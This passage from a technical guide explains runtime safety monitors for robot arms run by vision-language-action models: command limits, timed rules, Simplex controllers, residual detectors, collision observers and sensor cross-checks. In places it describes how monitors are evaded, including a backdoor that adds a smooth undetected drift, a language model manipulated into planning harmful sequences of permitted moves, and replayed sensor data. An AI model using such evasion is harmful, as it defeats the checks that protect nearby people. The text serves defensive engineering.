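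Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a similar flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, that let a modified app join a live session unnoticed alongside the real operator. INCIBE had not reported a fix. Both apps are a type of sender the robot expects, so a monitor would also have to count the open operator sessions, and the operator's screen should show the number. The same article covers a new public database of 255 flaws specific to robots. About 65% could be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user, and only half had confirmed evidence of a fix.

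### Limits on each command

Whoever sent it, a command should respect the robot's limits. Suppose that each joint of the example robot may turn between −2.8 and 2.8 radians, at up to 2 radians per second, and accelerate at up to 10 radians per second squared. (These limits are illustrative.) With *q*<sub>k</sub> as the target in cycle *k* and Δ*t* as the 1 ms cycle time, the checks on speed and acceleration are

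$$|q_k - q_{k-1}| \le v_{\max}\,\Delta t = 0.002\ \text{rad}$$

$$|q_k - 2q_{k-1} + q_{k-2}| \le a_{\max}\,\Delta t^2 = 0.00001\ \text{rad}$$

The second check would raise constant false alarms on a trajectory controller that interpolates linearly between the VLA's targets. If the commanded speed steps from 0.50 to 0.55 radian per second at a target, the change happens in one cycle, so the computed acceleration is 50 radians per second squared, five times the limit. Averaged over the 20 ms between targets, the acceleration is only 2.5 radians per second squared. The builder can switch the controller to smooth curves or compute acceleration over a longer window, but the longer window delays detection by about its own length.

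A position limit has to allow for braking. A joint turning at 2 radians per second needs 0.2 radians to stop at its maximum deceleration. To stop at 2.8 radians, it must start slowing at 2.6, so a check that triggers only when the target passes 2.8 is too late.

Torque depends on the distance between the target and the joint's measured angle. With the gain of 600 N·m per radian from the earlier example, a 0.125-radian jump in the target immediately calls for 75 N·m, even if the new target is well inside the joint's range. So the monitor should also compare each target with the measured angle.

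A command can keep every joint within its limit and still move the hand too fast. With the arm stretched out to 0.8 m, a shoulder turning at its permitted 2 radians per second moves the hand at 1.6 m/s, above the robot's 1 m/s maximum. The monitor therefore has to calculate the hand's position and speed from all the joint angles. It also needs the positions of the elbow and forearm for its workspace check, because an elbow can hit the shelf while the hand is safely above the table.

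An action chunk contains the next half second of movement, so the monitor can test all 25 targets before the arm executes the first. Because successive targets are 20 ms apart, a joint may move at most 0.04 radian between them. The same limit applies between the last target of one chunk and the first of the next. If the old chunk ends with the shoulder at 0.400 radian and the new one starts at 0.525, the joint would have to turn at 6.25 radians per second, and the monitor should block the new chunk.

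Slowing all the joints by the same factor keeps the hand on the intended path. Clipping only the shoulder's target to its limit would not be safe, because the other joints would carry on as planned and the hand would follow a path that neither the VLA nor the monitor had checked.

### Rules that involve time

Many safety rules depend on what happened earlier. Runtime verification can check such rules automatically. Someone writes the rule in a formal language, a tool turns it into a monitor, and the monitor evaluates the rule as events arrive.

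Take the rule "if a person is within 1 m, hand speed falls below 0.25 m/s within 0.2 s." With *d* as the person's distance and *v* as the hand's speed, a direct translation is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(d < 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.2]}\,(v < 0.25)\big)$$

**G** means "at all times" and **F** with its interval means "at some time in the next 0.2 s". A hand can satisfy this version by slowing for only an instant every 0.2 s and speeding up in between. The writer of the rule probably meant that the hand must slow down and stay slow. A stricter version requires the hand to be slower than 0.25 m/s whenever the person has been within 1 m for the past 0.2 s.

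The stricter version is also easy to compile, because the monitor needs only a timer that starts when the person comes within 1 m and resets when the person moves out of that range. The monitor reports a violation if the timer has reached 0.2 s and the hand is moving at 0.25 m/s or more.

In this invented log, a person walks toward the arm at 1.6 m/s and the robot brakes too gently.

| Time (s) | Person's distance (m) | Hand speed (m/s) | Timer (s) | Result |
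|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 1.05 | 0.80 | Off | Rule does not apply |
| 10.05 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.00 | Timer starts |
| 10.10 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.05 | Time remains |
| 10.15 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Time remains |
| 10.20 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Time remains |
| 10.25 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Violation |
| 10.30 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Violation |
| 10.35 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Rule satisfied again |

The alarm comes at 10.25 s, when the person is only 0.65 m away. By then the hand has already broken the rule, so this monitor can only report the failure.

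If the distance reading wavers between 0.99 and 1.01 m, the timer keeps restarting and may never reach 0.2 s. Resetting the timer only when the person is more than 1.1 m away prevents this. A missing reading should count as a person within 1 m, because otherwise a blocked sensor would disable the rule.

NASA's Ames Research Center has tools that automate the translation. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes how an engineer writes a requirement in restricted English and one tool converts it into a temporal logic formula like the one above. Other tools generate a monitor in C, suitable for strict deadlines, and package it as a ROS 2 node. The node runs only when new data arrive, so a separate timer should detect when a sensor stops sending.

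### A measured ROS monitor

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing runtime-verification tool to ROS 2 actions, which are requests for long operations such as driving to a place or moving an arm along a path. The monitor sits between the program that requests an operation and the program that carries it out, so it can refuse a request before the robot starts moving.

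They tested it on a simulated wheeled base with an arm, much like the example robot. Standard navigation software drove the base and separate software planned the arm's movements, and neither took the other's state into account. The monitor enforced three rules:

- The base may start driving only if the arm is folded or in a carrying position.
- While the base is driving, the monitor refuses new arm movements.
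- While the base is driving, the monitor refuses requests to open the gripper.

In one test, the robot received a request to open its gripper two metres into a five-metre drive with a box. It dropped the box without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and drove on. In the other test, the monitor blocked an arm movement that would otherwise have gone ahead during the drive. Neither test included a request to drive with the arm in a forbidden position.

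The rules as written also allow the arm to unfold while the base drives. Suppose the arm accepts a movement request while folded and a driving request arrives 10 ms later. The arm's request passes because the base is not yet driving, and the driving request passes because the arm has hardly moved and still counts as folded. Preventing this would require an additional rule that refuses driving requests while an arm movement is in progress.

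Once an operation has started, blocking the messages that report its progress doesn't stop the arm, so the monitor also has to send a cancellation.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando timed very short operations that computed number sequences, with and without the monitor. Across 7,600 configurations, the monitor made the median run 6.5 times as long. With one pair of programs, it added about 5 to 8 ms per operation for the sequence lengths they plotted. The median added delay over all configurations rose to 16.8 ms for the longest sequences. The tests used a rule that always passed, so a real rule would add some further delay. Part of the delay comes from waiting for a verdict on every message.

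This delay is minor for an operation that takes several seconds. Holding each chunk for 17 ms would use about 3% of the half second between chunks. Checking every joint target this way is impossible, because even 5 ms spans five control cycles.

### The safety controller

The timed rule above detected a violation too late to prevent it. A safety controller can prevent such violations by taking over while the robot can still stop in time.

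One such scheme is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, here the VLA with its trajectory controller, normally drives the arm. A second controller, simple enough to test thoroughly, is always ready to bring the arm to a safe state. In every cycle, a decision program checks whether the simple controller could still bring the arm to a safe state after one more cycle under the complex one. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over.

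In the invented log, the hand must be below 0.25 m/s by 10.25 s. The safety controller can brake at 5 m/s², and its signal takes 0.02 s to take effect, so it must take over by about 10.18 s. At that point the hand is still moving at 0.54 m/s and the timed rule has not yet been violated.

The same reasoning applies to obstacles. Suppose the decision program must stop the hand before it hits the shelf, with a cycle of 1 ms, a signal time of 20 ms and braking at 5 m/s². By the earlier stopping-distance formula, it must intervene 12 cm from the shelf at 1 m/s, about 1.2 cm at 0.25 m/s and about 3 mm at 0.1 m/s. The VLA can still bring a cup close to the shelf if it slows down on the way. Setting the cup down needs a separate rule that permits contact at very low speed.

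The scheme works only if the simple controller is as independent as the hardware monitor described earlier, with its own processor, its own sensors and a path to the brakes that the main computer can't block.

The builder also has to know that the simple controller will put the robot in a safe state. An arm on a wheeled base can usually brake and hold still, although this is dangerous if the arm has trapped someone's fingers. A humanoid that stops its motors may fall on the person it was avoiding. If a neural network keeps the robot balanced, as on Figure's humanoid, there may be no simple controller that can replace the network.

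After a takeover, the complex controller should not regain control automatically, because the two controllers could then switch back and forth several times a second. A later section on responding to alarms covers resuming work.

### A wrong movement that breaks no limit

The checks in this section don't catch the failure in the earlier example, where the VLA mistakes a reflection for the cup and the hand passes 10 cm to one side. The VLA's own node publishes the chunk on time and with a valid signature. No joint exceeds its limits, the hand stays inside the workspace, and nobody is near.

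An attacker can exploit the same gap. Adding 0.125 radian to the shoulder's path over a 2 s movement takes an extra 0.0625 radian per second, about 3% of the joint's speed limit. If the drift also starts and ends smoothly, as in the backdoor that Li and colleagues describe, the checks on successive commands will not detect it. An attacker can also manipulate a language model into planning a harmful task made up of permitted movements, which is a problem for monitoring learned policies.

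Tighter limits help a little. For the cup task, limiting the workspace to the table, the shelf and the space between them would stop the arm from reaching toward a person on the other side. A corridor narrow enough to catch the 10 cm error is harder to define. The monitor can draw one around a conventional planner's path, provided the planner located the cup correctly, but a VLA supplies only the next half second of motion, and the cup may be in a different place each time.

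## Comparing the robot's movement with a physical model

A robot arm can move differently from what a command requires even when the command passes every check. To detect this, the monitor uses a physical model to predict the arm's state a moment later from its present state and the command, then compares the prediction with the sensor readings. The difference between a measured value and the predicted one is the residual. Noise scatters single residuals around zero, but a residual that stays away from zero shows that something missing from the model is affecting the arm or its data, such as a slipping gear, an unexpected contact or a false sensor reading.

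The comparison doesn't test whether the command was sensible, so the residual stays near zero when the VLA reaches for a reflection.

### Predicting the next state

The simplest models have two equations:

$$x' = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

Here *x* is a list of numbers that describes the robot's state, *x'* is the state one time step later, *u* is the command and *y* is what the sensors should read. *A*, *B* and *C* are matrices (tables of coefficients).

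For one joint of the example robot, let the state be its angle and speed, and let *u* be the acceleration that the motor should produce. If the monitor checks the joint 100 times a second and ignores friction, the matrices are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.01\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0.01\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The new angle is the old angle plus 0.01 s of movement at the old speed, and the new speed is the old speed plus 0.01 s of acceleration. A joint at 20.0 degrees turning at 30 degrees per second should be at 20.3 degrees at the next check. If the encoder reads 21.1 degrees, the residual is 0.8 degrees.

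Friction changes these coefficients. Suppose the joint coasts with no motor torque, and three successive checks record speeds of 30.0, 29.4 and 28.8 degrees per second. Each speed is about 0.98 times the one before, so the lower-right entry of *A* should be 0.98, not 1. System identification does this for all the coefficients together. It takes recordings of normal runs and finds the set of coefficients *P* that minimises

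$$\sum_k \big(\hat y_k(P) - y_k\big)^2$$

the sum of the squared differences between the predicted readings ŷ and the recorded ones. The recordings have to cover the speeds, postures and loads of real work. If a gearbox was already worn when the builder made them, the model will treat the wear as normal.

Akowuah and Kong call this a grey-box approach because the form of the equations comes from physics and only the coefficients come from data. A black-box model, typically a neural network, learns the whole relationship from data.

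The choice of *u* affects which problems the model can reveal. If *u* is the joint's target angle, the model covers the joint controller as well as the arm, and a change to one of the controller's gains produces a residual. If *u* is the motor torque, the same change produces none, because the joint still responds to torque as it did before.

### A test on eleven vehicles

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, applied the state equations to drones and small ground rovers. Their *u* is the target state, such as the roll angle (sideways tilt) that a drone should reach, so the model includes the vehicle's controller. They approximated every controller with the same simple textbook type, so all vehicles of one kind could share a set of equations and differ only in the coefficients. They estimated each vehicle's coefficients from twenty recorded missions,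 although for one quadrotor the model's error stopped falling after about five.

In each cycle of the vehicle's main control loop, the check predicts the next reading, squares the difference from the actual one and averages the squares over a time window. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. If the window ends without an alarm, the check clears the total and restarts the model from the vehicle's measured state. Choi and colleagues set the window from the longest lag between the model and the vehicle in normal missions, and the threshold from the largest error in those missions. Their windows ranged from 0.5 to 4.7 s.

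They tested 11 combinations of a vehicle and its control software. Four of the vehicles were real and the rest simulated. The tests covered false sensor readings, false motor signals and altered controller settings. The team lacked equipment for attacks such as disturbing a gyroscope with sound, so they added code that changed the values inside the software.

The check added between 0.53% and 2.23% to processing time. It raised no alarm in 20 new normal missions per set-up and detected every attack in 20 further missions per set-up, after 0.2 s on average. The delay varied in the case studies on two real vehicles.

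| Vehicle | What the test altered | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Roll reading | 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | Signal to one motor | 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | A controller gain, by a factor of six | 1.1 s |
| Rover | Steering signal | 0.1 s |
| Rover | GPS position | 0.6 s |

The altered gain took longest to detect because it affects the movement only gradually. With a delay of 1.1 s, the example robot's hand would travel 1.22 m before stopping, too far to prevent most collisions.

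Twenty missions without a false alarm are also weak evidence that any single vehicle has a low false-alarm rate. If one mission in eight caused a false alarm, 20 clean missions in a row would still occur about 7% of the time. The result also depends on conditions such as wind. For a quadrotor making a sharp turn, the model's errors were small in winds of up to 25 m/s but much larger at 30 m/s. The model has to match the control software as well as the vehicle. When Choi and colleagues used a quadrotor's model on the same quadrotor with a different control program, the errors were substantial.

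### Adding up small residuals

A fixed window can split an anomaly in two. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by keeping a running total with no fixed end. At each check, it adds the size of the residual *r* and subtracts an allowance *b* for normal error, but never lets the total *S* fall below zero:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + |r| - b)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold. Suppose it checks a joint of the example robot 100 times a second with an allowance of 0.3 degrees and a threshold of 2 degrees. A steady residual of 0.8 degrees adds 0.5 degrees to *S* at each check, so *S* rises from 0 to 2.5 degrees in five checks and triggers the alarm.

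| Steady residual | Change in *S* per check | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 degrees | +0.5 | After 5 checks, or 0.05 s |
| 0.35 degrees | +0.05 | After 41 checks, or 0.41 s |
| 0.29 degrees | None, because *S* stays at zero | Never |

A rule that looked at one reading at a time and tolerated 1 degree would miss all three.

Fixed windows can miss a fault that spans two of them. Suppose the same monitor cleared its total after every tenth check, and a slipping gear caused a residual of 0.8 degrees for six checks, starting at the seventh check of a window. The total would reach 2.0 in the first window and 1.0 in the next, neither of which is above the threshold. CUSUM would raise an alarm at the fifth of the six checks.

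The allowance has to exceed the average size of the normal residual. If the residual has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees, its average size is 0.20 degrees and *S* keeps returning to zero. If the standard deviation is 0.4 degrees, the average size is 0.32 degrees, and *S* climbs to the threshold about once a second even when nothing is wrong. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show that a higher threshold cannot fix this because *S* eventually passes any threshold. But an allowance that is too large hides real faults.

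Several sensors can be combined into one score by squaring their residuals and scaling them by their normal variation. In normal operation, the score's average equals the number of sensors, so the allowance for the seven joint encoders must be greater than 7.

### SAVIOR and its successors

Quinonez and colleagues built SAVIOR to improve on the method of Choi and colleagues. SAVIOR also learns coefficients from normal runs, but it uses a different model and alarm rule.

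SAVIOR uses nonlinear models. The sideways push on a tilted drone is proportional to the sine of the tilt angle, but a linear model treats it as proportional to the angle itself. The two differ by 0.5% at 10 degrees and by almost 9% at 40 degrees, so a linear model makes its largest errors in sharp manoeuvres. For a quadcopter, SAVIOR uses the 12 standard equations of motion and has to learn only seven values, such as the mass and the thrust of the rotors. For a car, it uses equations that derive the turning rate from the speed and the steering angle.

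An extended Kalman filter turns these equations into predictions. A Kalman filter alternates between predicting the state and correcting the prediction with the latest measurement, and the extended version handles nonlinear equations by approximating them with straight lines around the current state. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain each value is:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{uncertainty of prediction}}{\text{uncertainty of prediction} + \text{uncertainty of measurement}}$$

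If the measurement is three times as uncertain as the prediction, the gain is 0.25. With a prediction of 20.3 degrees and a reading of 21.1 degrees, the filter's new estimate is 20.5 degrees. The residual between the reading and the prediction, 0.8 degrees, goes into a CUSUM total for that sensor.

SAVIOR's check just before the motor command produced the delays given earlier, 0.2 s on the drone and 0.1 s on the car. In the drone test, false GPS data steered the drone off course. In the car test, a false camera image made the line the car was following appear shifted by 0.5 m. Software inserted the false readings, as in the earlier study.

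Quinonez and colleagues then compared SAVIOR with their own version of the earlier method, which used a linear model and a 3 s window. On the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%. The earlier method had a false alarm rate of about 40% when set to detect nearly all of them. The results on the car were similar. SAVIOR still raised false alarms in simulated gusts because its model did not include wind. Adding wind sensor readings to the model prevented these false alarms in the simulation.

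*AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) compares its detector, also called AVMON, with the older SAVIOR. AVMON adds a neural network that learns the errors the Kalman filter usually makes, for example in sharp turns, and subtracts them from the residual. The researchers tested it on a small real car, on a real drone autopilot connected to a simulated drone, and in a driving simulator. AVMON raised alarms 0.6 s sooner than SAVIOR on average. At equal sensitivity on the quadrotor, its false alarm rate was below 1%, against more than 30% for SAVIOR. On a ground vehicle, SAVIOR missed GPS errors smaller than 5 m, which AVMON detected.

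In each of these studies, the newest detector has almost no false alarms, while its predecessor has a false alarm rate of 30% or 40%, even though it had almost none in its own paper. The newer methods may well be better, but the rates clearly depend on the vehicle, the missions and how carefully each detector was tuned. A builder can't assume that a published false alarm rate will hold for another robot.

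AVMON's neural network check took 4.1 ms on the car and 12 ms on the drone set-up. On comparable hardware, the example robot could run such a check alongside its 1 ms control loop but not inside it.

### The largest deviation that stays hidden

In the CUSUM example, a residual of 0.29 degrees could last all day without triggering an alarm. At 0.8 m from the shoulder, that angle corresponds to a displacement of 4 mm. The position error can grow beyond 4 mm, however, if the readings contain a small persistent error and the controller keeps acting on them.

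Every detector that compares a robot's movement with a physical model misses some anomalies. Quinonez and colleagues point out that a robot with a perfect model would need no sensors, since it could calculate where it was. Real models have errors, and because the monitor has to tolerate them, it also tolerates anomalies of the same size.

A Kalman filter moves its estimate toward the measurements, so if a reading stays wrong for a long time, the estimate can follow it and the residual can shrink. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that methods relying on an extended Kalman filter performed worse when false data lasted a long time or affected several sensors. The tests used a simulated cart that balances a pole.

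Detection rates measured on large, sudden errors are a poor measure of this weakness. A fairer one is the worst undetected deviation, which is the farthest the robot could be from its proper position after a given time without an alarm. Any detector can catch smaller errors if it raises more false alarms, so Murguia and Ruths tune the detectors to the same false alarm rate before calculating an upper limit on the undetected error for each. Quinonez and colleagues measured the deviation over 35 s and found it smaller with SAVIOR than with the earlier method. In one flight test of the altitude reading, the earlier method missed a deviation large enough to crash the drone, while with SAVIOR the drone returned to its proper height.

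The builder can use the same figure when planning the robot's movements. If the hand can be 3 cm off without triggering an alarm, a path that passes 2 cm from a person or a stack of plates is unsafe, even when the monitor is working properly.

### Estimating outside torque on an arm

An arm is harder to model than one joint. Bending the elbow changes the torque that the shoulder needs, and gravity pulls differently in every posture. The standard equation for the whole arm is

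$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) + \tau_F = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

On the left, *M* is the arm's inertia, the *C* term covers the forces that moving joints exert on one another, *g* is the torque due to gravity and *τ*<sub>F</sub> is friction. On the right, *τ*<sub>m</sub> is the motor torque and *τ*<sub>ext</sub> is the external torque, which is zero unless something touches the arm.

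To solve this equation for *τ*<sub>ext</sub>, a monitor needs the joint acceleration. Arms rarely measure it, and calculating it from encoder readings magnifies noise. With a 1 ms cycle, an error of 0.00001 radian in one angle reading becomes an error of at least 10 radians per second squared in the acceleration. For a joint that moves an inertia of 1 kg·m², that produces a false torque of 10 N·m, as large as the torque from many collisions.

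The momentum observer avoids this calculation. The arm's generalised momentum is its inertia times its joint speeds, *p* = *M*(*q*)q̇. Differentiating *p*, substituting the arm's equation and using the identity Ṁ = *C* + *C*<sup>T</sup> gives

$$\dot p = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}} - \tau_F + C^{T}\dot q - g$$

which contains no acceleration. The observer keeps its own estimate of the momentum, p̂, which it updates from the known terms and from its output *r*:

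$$\dot{\hat p} = \tau_m - \tau_F + C^{T}\dot q - g + r, \qquad r = K(p - \hat p)$$

Subtracting the second equation for momentum from the first leaves

$$\dot r = K(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$$

The output *r* therefore moves toward the outside torque, at a rate set by the gain *K*. If a contact suddenly applies a constant torque, then

$$r(t) = \tau_{\text{ext}}\,(1 - e^{-Kt})$$

With *K* = 50 per second and an outside torque of 10 N·m, *r* reaches an alarm threshold of 4 N·m after about 10 ms.

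| Outside torque | Alarm with *K* = 50 per second | Alarm with *K* = 200 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 N·m | 4.5 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 10 N·m | 10 ms | 2.6 ms |
| 5 N·m | 32 ms | 8 ms |
| 4 N·m or less | Never | Never |

A higher gain makes the signal respond faster but also passes more noise. According to *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025), high gains lead to false alarms, and low gains delay the signal so much that the monitor misses contacts. The paper adds inertial sensors to avoid this trade-off.

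In a real collision the torque builds up over time. In the earlier example of fingers trapped against the shelf, the hand moved at 0.1 m/s against a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, so the force rose by 2,500 N every second. If the hand is 0.8 m from the shoulder and pushes at right angles to the line between them, the observer with *K* = 50 raises its alarm after 9.7 ms, just inside the 10 ms available. At 0.4 m from the shoulder, the same force produces half the torque and the alarm takes 14 ms, which is too late. A force along an outstretched arm produces almost no torque at any joint, so the observer can miss it.

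The observer also helps to locate the contact. In *Robot Collisions*, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) write that each component of the momentum responds only to torque on its own joint, whereas methods based on acceleration spread the effect of one collision over several joints. A push on the forearm can therefore appear at the shoulder and elbow but not at the wrist. Haddadin and his colleagues say that KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB have used their methods in commercial arms.

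*SafePR* (2025) reports experiments on a parallel robot, in which several limbs hold one platform. Using only joint angles and motor currents, the robot located each contact and classified it as a collision or clamping in the same time step that it detected it, in all 72 experiments. It detected stronger contacts sooner, as the formula predicts, and its reaction took 50 to 75 ms to end a collision. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 5 to 7.5 cm in that time. Releasing a clamped object took longer as the contact force increased. A serial arm like the example robot has heavier moving parts and more joint friction, so its results would differ.

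### Learning an arm's model

The observer's accuracy depends on the values it uses for inertia, gravity and friction, which manufacturers rarely publish. Mamedov and Mikhel (2020), in *Practical Aspects of Model-Based Collision Detection*, worked through the whole process on a UR10e industrial arm. They concluded that learning the model is critical for accuracy, and that the choice between observers should be based mostly on computing time and ease of tuning.

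The linear model has 14 parameters per joint. Ten describe the mass of the moving part and how it is distributed, one is the motor's inertia, and three cover friction and a constant offset in the current. A seven-joint robot has 98 parameters, but some have no effect on the motion and others affect it only in combination, so the builder reduces them to a smaller set that the data can determine.

The arm then follows a path chosen so that each remaining value measurably affects the torques, often a sum of sine waves at each joint. Random movements between points will probably not work, because different sets of values could explain the recordings equally well. The builder fits the values by least squares and requires them to be physically possible, with no negative masses, then tests how well the model predicts torque on a different path. If the arm reports motor current but not torque, the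 builder can find the conversion between the two in another experiment with a known weight in the hand.

When a joint turns horizontally, gravity has no effect, so the motor torque that keeps it at a constant speed equals friction. If the motor needs 6 N·m at 0.5 rad/s and 7 N·m at 1 rad/s, friction is 5 N·m plus 2 N·m for each rad/s. Real friction is less regular, especially near standstill, and may require a more detailed curve.

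### Why a healthy arm raises alarms

The observer cannot separate outside torque from errors in its own model. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026) shows this on a seven-joint Franka arm. The researchers moved a simulated arm and the real one along the same circle with nothing touching either. On the real arm, the observer's output varied strongly with posture. They concluded that friction and other unmodelled effects prevent the ordinary momentum observer from reliably replacing a force sensor.

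Picking something up has a similar effect. A full 0.3 kg cup held 0.8 m from the shoulder adds 2.4 N·m of torque, more than half of the 4 N·m threshold. A 1 kg bottle at the same distance adds 7.8 N·m and triggers an alarm as soon as the arm lifts it. The monitor can add the load to the model after the fingers close, using the object's known weight or the change in *r* during a slow lift.

If the gripper has closed but the shoulder's *r* doesn't change by roughly 2.4 N·m during the lift, the VLA has probably missed the cup. This test needs no camera, but friction errors of 1 or 2 N·m would make it unreliable for light objects.

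Some tasks require contact. When the arm sets the cup on the shelf, the shelf pushes back and *r* rises as it would in a collision. Haddadin and colleagues distinguish accidental from intentional contact in a separate step after detection, because the distinction depends on the task and on what people nearby are doing. A conventional program can signal the monitor before setting the cup down, but a VLA's chunk contains only target positions, so the monitor has to infer intended contact from other evidence, such as the robot's hand moving slowly near the shelf. Even then, it should allow only a limited torque in the expected direction, since fingers may be under the cup.

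Walking robots make intended contact at every step, and the forces on the legs depend on which feet are on the ground. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists residual checks that account for gait and foot contact as research for the next three to five years. A builder who mounted the example robot's arm on legs could not reuse its observer unchanged.

### Distinguishing a worn joint from a collision

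Haddadin and colleagues trace the momentum method back to work that treated collisions as motor faults. The same output can therefore reveal both collisions and motor faults, so the monitor has to tell them apart by their patterns.

If the gearbox of the horizontal joint in the friction example wears until friction is 2 N·m higher at every speed, the model still uses the old friction value, so *r* settles at −2 N·m when the joint turns forward and at +2 N·m when it turns back. Torque from a collision does not usually change sign with the direction of travel, and it disappears when the contact ends.

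Wear also distorts collision detection before it triggers an alarm itself. With the threshold at 4 N·m, a contact that opposes the movement now triggers an alarm at only 2 N·m, while a push in the direction of travel must exceed 6 N·m.

Motor current shows that the motor is working harder but not why. A torque sensor on the arm's side of the gearbox can answer that, because most of the friction lies on the motor's side. With the joint turning steadily at 1 radian per second, the readings would be:

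| Condition | Torque calculated from motor current | Torque sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy joint, moving freely | 7 N·m | 0 |
| Worn gearbox, moving freely | 9 N·m | 0 |
| Healthy joint, pushing against a contact of 2 N·m | 9 N·m | 2 N·m |

Motor temperature helps detect anomalies on arms without torque sensors. Heat in the motor windings rises with the square of the current, so an increase in torque from 7 to 9 N·m produces about 65% more heat. A collision that lasts a fraction of a second hardly warms the motor, but a worn joint runs hotter throughout the shift. The comparison should use the same task and a similar room temperature, because cold grease also raises friction for the first minutes of work.

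If one motor delivers less torque than its current indicates, *r* changes at that joint alone, while contact at the robot's hand usually changes it at several joints. De Luca's *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)* distinguishes between detecting a fault, isolating which fault it is, and identifying how it develops over time. Some causes are hard to isolate. For example, a push on the upper arm can also change *r* at a single joint.

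The monitor should therefore run two checks on *r*. The first is a simple threshold in the control loop, which catches collisions within milliseconds. The second can run on the logged data at the end of each shift. It averages *r* for each joint and direction of travel and applies CUSUM to the averages. This check can use a much smaller allowance because averaging removes most of the noise.

### False readings that fit the model

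False sensor data may also leave a residual, because an invented angle rarely matches the torque that the motors are producing. But an attacker can replay genuine readings from an earlier run, which do match one another. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), which studies industrial arms, notes that such replays can deceive physics-based checks, and that these checks tend to raise frequent false alarms. The risk of replay is another reason to take torque readings directly from the motor electronics.

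A drifting encoder is harder to detect because its readings still agree with the commands, but the error can show up in the torque needed to hold the arm against gravity. Suppose the example robot's arm has a mass of 6 kg centred 0.4 m from the shoulder, and the encoder reads 45 degrees above horizontal when the true angle is 52 degrees. The motor then needs about 2.2 N·m less torque than the model predicts. This difference is below the 4 N·m collision threshold, but the slow check could detect it. Near horizontal, the same 7-degree error changes the torque by only 0.2 N·m.

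If a joint turns about a vertical axis, gravity exerts no torque about that axis at any joint angle. The encoder error that made the hand pass 10 cm to one side of the cup is in such a joint, so the physical model would predict the arm's torques correctly even though the hand missed.

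## Comparing the sensors with one another

A second sensor that measures the arm's position in a different way can reveal the drifting shoulder encoder that the physical model misses. If the encoder readings put the hand over the cup but a camera shows the hand 10 cm to one side, at least one of them is wrong, and the monitor can raise an alarm without predicting any movement.

The comparison works only if the two sensors fail independently. Two encoders on one power supply can fail together, and an intruder on the main computer can make all the readings agree.

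Most robots already combine sensor readings to improve accuracy. But sensor fusion gives the most weight to the sensor with the lowest estimated uncertainty, which helps an attacker who targets that sensor. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on sensors, describes cases in which the inertial sensors and the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) were both uncertain, so GPS dominated the combined estimate and false GPS signals could take it over. The monitor should therefore compare the readings before fusion.

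### Checking each sensor alone

Some faults show in a single sensor's data, and the tests for them cost almost nothing. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| Symptom | Test on the example robot | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image | A raw frame has the same hash as the previous one | The driver sent one frame twice |
| Black image | Brightness is below the lowest value in normal runs | Someone switched off the light |
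| Impossible jump | A joint angle changes by more than 0.004 radian in 1 ms, twice the speed limit | A lost reading in between |
| Missing noise | The current of a powered motor stays exactly constant for 100 ms | The electronics round the value coarsely |
| Late data | No new frame arrives for 100 ms | A busy network |

The hash test works because camera noise changes some pixels in every frame, even when nothing in the room moves. An attacker who replays a series of old frames would pass it, but the monitor can also keep the hashes of the past hour. That takes 3.5 MB per camera and exposes any exact copy of a frame from that hour.

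A frozen camera needs to be caught early because the robot's commands look normal at first. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) blacked out or froze one camera of a simulated arm running the VLAs π0.5 and GR00T. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, the arm's commands pointed in almost the same direction as with a working camera. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, the directions were unrelated. When the wrist camera was frozen from the start, GR00T drove at least one joint past its speed limit in 82.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% when the image was black. The hash test would have caught the fault at the next frame.

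A Kalman filter provides another test as a by-product. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the filter can square each residual, divide the square by the expected variance and reject the reading if the result is too large. A residual of 0.8 degrees with an expected standard deviation of 0.25 degrees scores 10.2, above the limit of 6.6 that only 1% of normal readings exceed. The moving average of the scores should stay near 1, and a sustained change in it reveals gradual deterioration.

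The filter can also give a failing sensor less weight, such as a camera in the rain while the radar still works. PX4 ignores readings that fail a similar test, and *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) explains that PX4 treats prolonged rejection as a sign of spoofing or a sensor fault. However, giving one sensor less weight gives the others more influence. The monitor should report every such change, because an attacker could dazzle the camera and then spoof the sensor that replaces it.

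### Two encoders on one joint

Many robot joints have one encoder on the motor and another after the gearbox. The motor's angle *θ*<sub>m</sub>, divided by the gear ratio *r*, should equal the joint's angle *θ*<sub>l</sub> plus a small twist in the transmission:

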